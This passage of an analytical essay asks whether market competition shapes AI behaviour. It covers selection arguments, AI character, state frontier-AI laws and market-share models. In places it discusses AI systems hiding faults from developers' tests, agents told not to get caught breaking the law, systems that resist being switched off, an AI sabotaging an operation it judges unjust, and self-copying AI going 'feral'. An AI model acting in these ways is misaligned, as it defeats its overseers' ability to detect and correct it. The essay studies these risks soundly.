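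Real purchases after a safety disclosure might be more informative. The announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra came at the end of September, so any effect should appear in October's figures. In the Ramp payment records, the share of American firms paying OpenAI stayed at 40.6% that month, while Anthropic's share rose by about a percentage point. There is no sign that firms left OpenAI or that its caution attracted new ones.

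But these figures could easily miss an effect. If 2% of OpenAI's business customers had left over safety, its share would have fallen by 0.8 points, which is less than it gained in September alone, so new customers could have replaced them in the same month. A count of firms also misses work that they move between suppliers. OpenAI's share of token purchases did fall over the next few weeks, but prices and rival products were changing at the same time, so the announcement may not have been the cause.

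The news was also ambiguous. One buyer might conclude that OpenAI's models are becoming deceptive, and another that OpenAI can be trusted to catch the problem. If equal numbers reacted each way, the total would not change, even though safety had influenced them all.

The retirement of GPT-4o is also hard to interpret, because it took place in February 2026, the same month as Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising and the start of the public dispute over military use. Payment records from firms would also largely miss the consumers who cared about the old model. An experiment like the one on Bing would be more informative. Researchers could pay people to use a less flattering assistant for a few weeks, then let them choose which one to keep at a range of prices.

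## Whether competition fixes how AI systems behave

Users' approval helped push GPT-4o toward flattering them, which OpenAI hadn't intended. Customers' choices might shape other traits in the same way, including more dangerous ones. If competition determines how AI systems behave whatever their developers intend, it hardly matters whether a careful or careless developer gets ahead.

### The argument from natural selection

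Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. AI systems vary because developers build many of them and adapt them to different jobs. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers reuse code, data and training methods, and some spread faster because more customers want them.

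Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents can do everything the first company's can, and can sometimes also profit by breaking the law. Similarly, a firm will probably keep a system whose removal would disrupt its daily work for longer than one that is easy to switch off.

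Small advantages compound over generations. If half of all agents start with the looser rule, and in each generation firms copy each of them 10% more often than each stricter agent, the looser kind makes up 52% of agents after one generation, 72% after ten and 92% after twenty-five.

Hendrycks thinks competition has already been eroding safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could inspect. Deep learning systems replaced programs of this kind because they could do far more, although even their developers don't fully understand how they work. But this is a weak precedent, because developers had no safer product that could do the same job. Nobody had a transparent program that could write a good essay, for example.

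Lewontin's conditions also do not determine which traits will spread. If customers preferred honest systems and could recognise them, the same three conditions would make honesty more common.

### Breeding AI like dogs

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich base their reply on this gap. They agree that AI systems meet the three conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Breeders have killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich answer that the difference is decisive for predicting whether the result will be selfish.

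Boudry and Friederich judge whether AI is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. Developers decide which AI models to train, release and copy. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild, so by this test AI is domesticated for now. As they acknowledge, that doesn't make it safe, because some breeders want vicious dogs and an army may want lethal AI.

They also deny that competition must make a technology more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety, regulators set standards, and a serious failure could ruin a company. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed poor security at Pan Am and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

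The comparison with airlines depends on people noticing failures. People hear about plane crashes, but few notice that an assistant agrees with them too often. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that a breeder can act "only on external and visible characters". Developers can look further than customers by testing their models, but they too can only remove the faults they find. Boudry and Friederich compare developers to early plant breeders, who chose plants deliberately but knew nothing about genes and sometimes ended up with poisonous potatoes.

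A model that understands how developers test it might also hide its faults. Suppose 10 out of 100 candidate models have a dangerous fault, and a test catches 8 of them. Discarding those 8 leaves 2 faulty models out of 92, a big improvement. But the test misses these two, so running it again will not help, and later models may inherit their fault.

Boudry and Friederich reply that a model must already be selfish to hide its selfishness, so hiding it can't explain where the selfishness came from. They also see no reason to expect models to grow a little more selfish with each generation without developers noticing and responding. This is a fair answer to the claim that selection creates selfishness, but a weaker one to the worry that a fault could arise by accident in training and then survive because it is hard to detect.

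Both sides agree that if AI systems began copying themselves without human control, they would "go feral", as Boudry and Friederich put it, and the ones best at surviving and acquiring resources would spread. Domestication better describes systems that companies build and sell. Their behaviour depends on what developers and customers want and can detect, and on how much choice competition leaves the developers.

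### How much choice developers have

MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue in *The importance of AI character* that developers have enough choice over a system's character, meaning stable tendencies such as how honest or obedient it is, for that choice to matter a great deal. In one of their examples, an AI that manages a company's deliveries notices that someone is ordering what looks like the equipment for a biological weapon. The AI does nothing if its developer trained it only to do its job, but contacts the authorities if it was trained to be a good citizen.

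The essay takes seriously the objection that competition will override companies' choices about AI character. A company whose AI has an unpopular character will lose customers, and users can often change a model's behaviour through instructions or further training. A critic in the online discussion of *AI character is a big deal*, a version of the same essay, went further and argued that technical and competitive constraints determine most of what Anthropic will aim for. The critic added that the tasks Anthropic trains Claude on affect the model much more than its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. One co-author replied by comparing the constitution to a carmaker's design documents and the training to its factory. If the factory produces a different car, something has gone wrong, but the design still mattered. The critic is right that a written character matters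 only as far as training produces it, and outsiders can't easily check how far that is.

MacAskill and Davidson first reply that competition only loosely limits how AI systems behave. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok behave differently, and all have customers. Many users also have no firm view of what they want. Someone who asks an AI how to vote, for example, might be happy with several kinds of answer.

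This view fits the survey in which users rated ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek almost equally. But the limits are much tighter when a powerful customer knows exactly what it wants, as Anthropic found when it refused the US military's terms. MacAskill and Davidson foresee this danger in another example, in which an AI sabotages a military operation it considers unjust and the government switches to a competitor's more obedient model. They suggest agreeing on limits with governments in advance.

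They also argue that some changes have almost no commercial downside because they affect only rare situations. Few customers will ever use an AI during an attempted coup, so the market puts little direct pressure on how it behaves in one.

This is right if the AI can recognise the situation. Suppose one conversation in a million is part of a real coup plot. Refusing to help with it loses one customer at most. But if the AI wrongly refuses to help in one ordinary conversation in a thousand, it annoys about a thousand people for every plotter it stops. A buyer may also object to the rule itself, however rarely it applies, as the US military did to Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons.

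MacAskill and Davidson's third reply is that competition may have more than one stable outcome. People might come to expect AI to have ethical commitments and be shocked when it helps with something wrong. Or they might come to see it as a tool that should help with anything legal. Either way, companies would build what people expected, and using those products would strengthen the expectation.

This kind of feedback produces path dependence, but there is little evidence yet of how strong the feedback is. MacAskill and Davidson point out that public attitudes to nuclear power, the pesticide DDT and facial recognition have changed a great deal. These changes show that early events can shape opinion, but they also suggest that later events can reshape it. This rejoinder is therefore the least certain of the three, though it would matter most if true, because an early choice could then last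 without anyone still defending it.

### How early choices could reach later systems

An early choice can last only if something carries it into later systems. Training data is the most direct route, since developers can train new models on text that older ones wrote. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who told a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers, and it sometimes became obsessed with cats too, even though the data contained no mention of them.

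Researchers have reported this effect in several models from OpenAI and in two smaller open-weight models. But the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a method of further training that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. If so, the effect may not occur when developers train all of a model's parameters. Either way, a new model can still pick up a trait from text that displays it openly.

Companies also copy one another. Hendrycks gives the example of Microsoft. Its Internet Explorer once dominated web browsing, but its current browser, Edge, uses the same technology as Google's Chrome. MacAskill and Davidson expect the leading AI developers to copy whatever seems to work. So a careful developer could influence the whole market without winning it, if rivals adopt its methods. But rivals have more reason to copy what customers notice. A company that trains its model on Claude's answers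 to programming questions may get much of Claude's skill but little of its caution.

An AI's character could also persist because employees may resist changing methods they are used to. In the discussion of *AI character is a big deal*, a co-author added that the public might expect a character to persist, or that companies might "lazily stick with" it. But the campaign for GPT-4o shows that users' attachment to a model can achieve little.

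AI systems that help build their successors could pass on traits more reliably than people do. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) points out that human values change partly because parents can't precisely determine their children's values, whereas an AI's designers could choose its preferences. They could also keep a copy of the original system and use it to check that later systems still had the same goals.

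Whether a trait lasts depends heavily on how accurately it is copied. If each new model has a 90% chance of keeping a trait, and the trait never returns once lost, it has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten generations. If each model has a 99% chance of keeping it, the chance of surviving rises to 90%. The same accuracy would preserve a bad trait just as well. Hendrycks expects the systems with the loosest limits to improve fastest and drift furthest from their designers' intentions, so handing development to AI could also make the original character disappear sooner.

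### How long a better design needs

Whether competition removes a trait in time to matter, or spreads a better design in time to help, depends on how fast market shares change. Shares are easiest to follow as odds. If a new design has 20% of a market and its rival has 80%, its odds are 20/80, or 0.25. If the odds grow at a steady rate s per month, then

odds after t months = starting odds × e^(st)

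Growing from 1% of the market to 50% means raising the odds from 1/99 to 1. That takes about 4.6/s months, where 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 99.

| Monthly growth in odds | From 1% to 10% | From 10% to 50% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 240 months | 220 months | 460 months |
| 5% | 48 months | 44 months | 92 months |
| 10% | 24 months | 22 months | 46 months |
| 20% | 12 months | 11 months | 23 months |

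A new design takes more than half of this time to get from 1% to 10%. An early purchase by a government or large company could therefore save it years, even if the purchase was small compared with the whole market.

By the same formula, a design with a safety feature that lowers its odds by 1% a month would take 38 years to fall from half the market to 1%. This supports MacAskill and Davidson's point that, if AI advances very quickly, there may not be time for competition to remove choices that are only slightly disadvantageous. If the feature lowered the odds by 20% a month, the same fall would take less than two years.

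Selection would act much faster on AI that copies itself than on commercial AI. An advantage of 1% per generation takes about 460 generations to raise a variant from 1% to half of the population. For a company that releases four models a year, that would take about 115 years. A program that copied itself every minute would need less than eight hours. Hendrycks's warning about the speed of AI evolution is therefore much more convincing for self-copying systems than for commercial ones.

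The business payment data give a rough idea of how fast a real market can move. In January 2026, 0.54 firms paid Anthropic for every firm that paid OpenAI, according to Ramp. By October the ratio was 1.10, according to Kharazian, which is growth of about 8% a month. If we treat the ratio as odds, a design growing at that rate would need about 58 months to go from a 1% share to 50%.

This is only an illustration. Many firms pay both companies, so the ratio does not compare shares of one market. The growth was also very uneven. On the April figures Axios reported, the ratio had grown by 22% a month since January, which would cut the 58 months to about 20. From April to October, using Ramp's revised method for both months, it grew by only 2% a month, which would mean 18 years. Anthropic was also well established by January, and an unknown company with 1% of the market might grow more slowly.

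### What a late design has to overcome

Steady growth in odds assumes that a small design can grow as easily as a large one. In Arthur's model it can't, because each earlier adopter makes the leading technology more attractive. Suppose two designs differ only in safety, and a buyer is considering the safer one, which arrived late. The buyer will choose it if

v − a > b(1 − c)L + k

On the left, v is what the buyer personally gains from the extra safety, and a is the safety cost. On the right, L is the incumbent's lead in adopters, and b is the value of each one to the buyer. Compatibility, c, is the fraction of that value people still get when they choose the other design. It is 0 if the designs can't work together and 1 if they work together perfectly. The last term, k, is the buyer's switching cost, which is zero for a first-time buyer.

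In the invented example below, the incumbent is 100 adopters ahead, and each adopter is worth 0.1. At first, v = 1, a = 2, c = 0 and k = 3.

| What changes | Left side | Right side | Does the buyer choose the safer design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 13 | No |
| Compatibility rises to 0.9 and the switching cost falls to 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 | No |
| The buyer's gain from safety rises to 5 and the safety cost falls to 0.5 | 4.5 | 13 | No |
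| All of these | 4.5 | 1.5 | Yes |

Buyers will switch to a safer design only if they have a reason to want it and leaving the incumbent isn't too expensive. For businesses that buy AI models, switching costs are probably small already, since Ramp calls the cost of moving between Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools minimal. The main obstacle is then that buyers have too little reason to want the safer design. That could change if firms come to depend on agents that hold years of their records, because leaving would become more expensive.

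### Matching the remedy to the cause

Portability, the ability to take one's data and settings to a rival, makes switching easier. Open standards let tools made for one model work with another. Both reduce lock-in, but they make it as easy to move to a less safe design as to a safer one.

When buyers ignore safety, the remedy depends on the reason. Disclosure helps buyers who care about safety but can't tell which product is safer, and independent audits give them reason to believe what a company discloses. Neither helps much if most of the harm falls on other people. Liability deals with this by making the company pay for the harm. If an AI product has a one in 10,000 chance per customer of causing $1 million of harm to others, the expected harm is $100 per customer. A developer that must pay for the harm has a reason to spend up to $100 per customer to prevent it, while one that isn't liable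 may spend nothing.

Rules that apply to every company reduce the disadvantage of being careful. If safety checks cost $2 per customer and only one company runs them, that company has to charge more or earn less. Requiring every company to run them prevents the careful company from losing customers to rivals that would otherwise skip them.

Three American states now have laws of this kind for developers of the most advanced models. The dates and deadlines for California come from Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) and Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. Those for Illinois come from the law firm Wilson Sonsini and from the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The last two rows are based on MultiState's *State AI Safety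 Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Independent audits | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
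| Lets people who are harmed sue | No | No | No |

All three rely mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. California and Illinois also protect employees who report safety problems, which helps with faults that customers can't see. SB 53 is a "very light-touch approach", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. It is much narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2024.

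Illinois's audits go further, because an outsider has to check what the company says. An earlier draft of SB 53 would also have required yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to another California State Assembly analysis. But the Illinois auditors will check whether a company complies with the law, not whether its models are safe, so a company with a modest safety plan might pass by following it.

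The laws also work as common rules. They cover any developer whose models people in the three states can use, which in effect means every major developer in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A developer can't escape them by moving its headquarters. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws share one template. This gives some support to MacAskill and Davidson's view that regulation is path dependent, since California's choices shaped the later states' laws. But legislators may simply have thought the template was good.

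Liability is the weakest part. Only a state's attorney general can enforce these laws, although someone harmed by an AI system may still be able to sue under other laws. In Illinois the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the software distributor Carahsoft. The larger sum is about 0.02% of the sales OpenAI expected in 2025. A fine this small gives a company little reason to delay a profitable model, though the bad publicity might give it one.

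The laws also cover only the most severe harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, so they would probably not have stopped the flattering version of GPT-4o. Their heaviest duties fall on large developers, so small companies avoid much of the paperwork whether they have a safer design or are careless. California's legislature acknowledged in the text of SB 53, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require further legislation.
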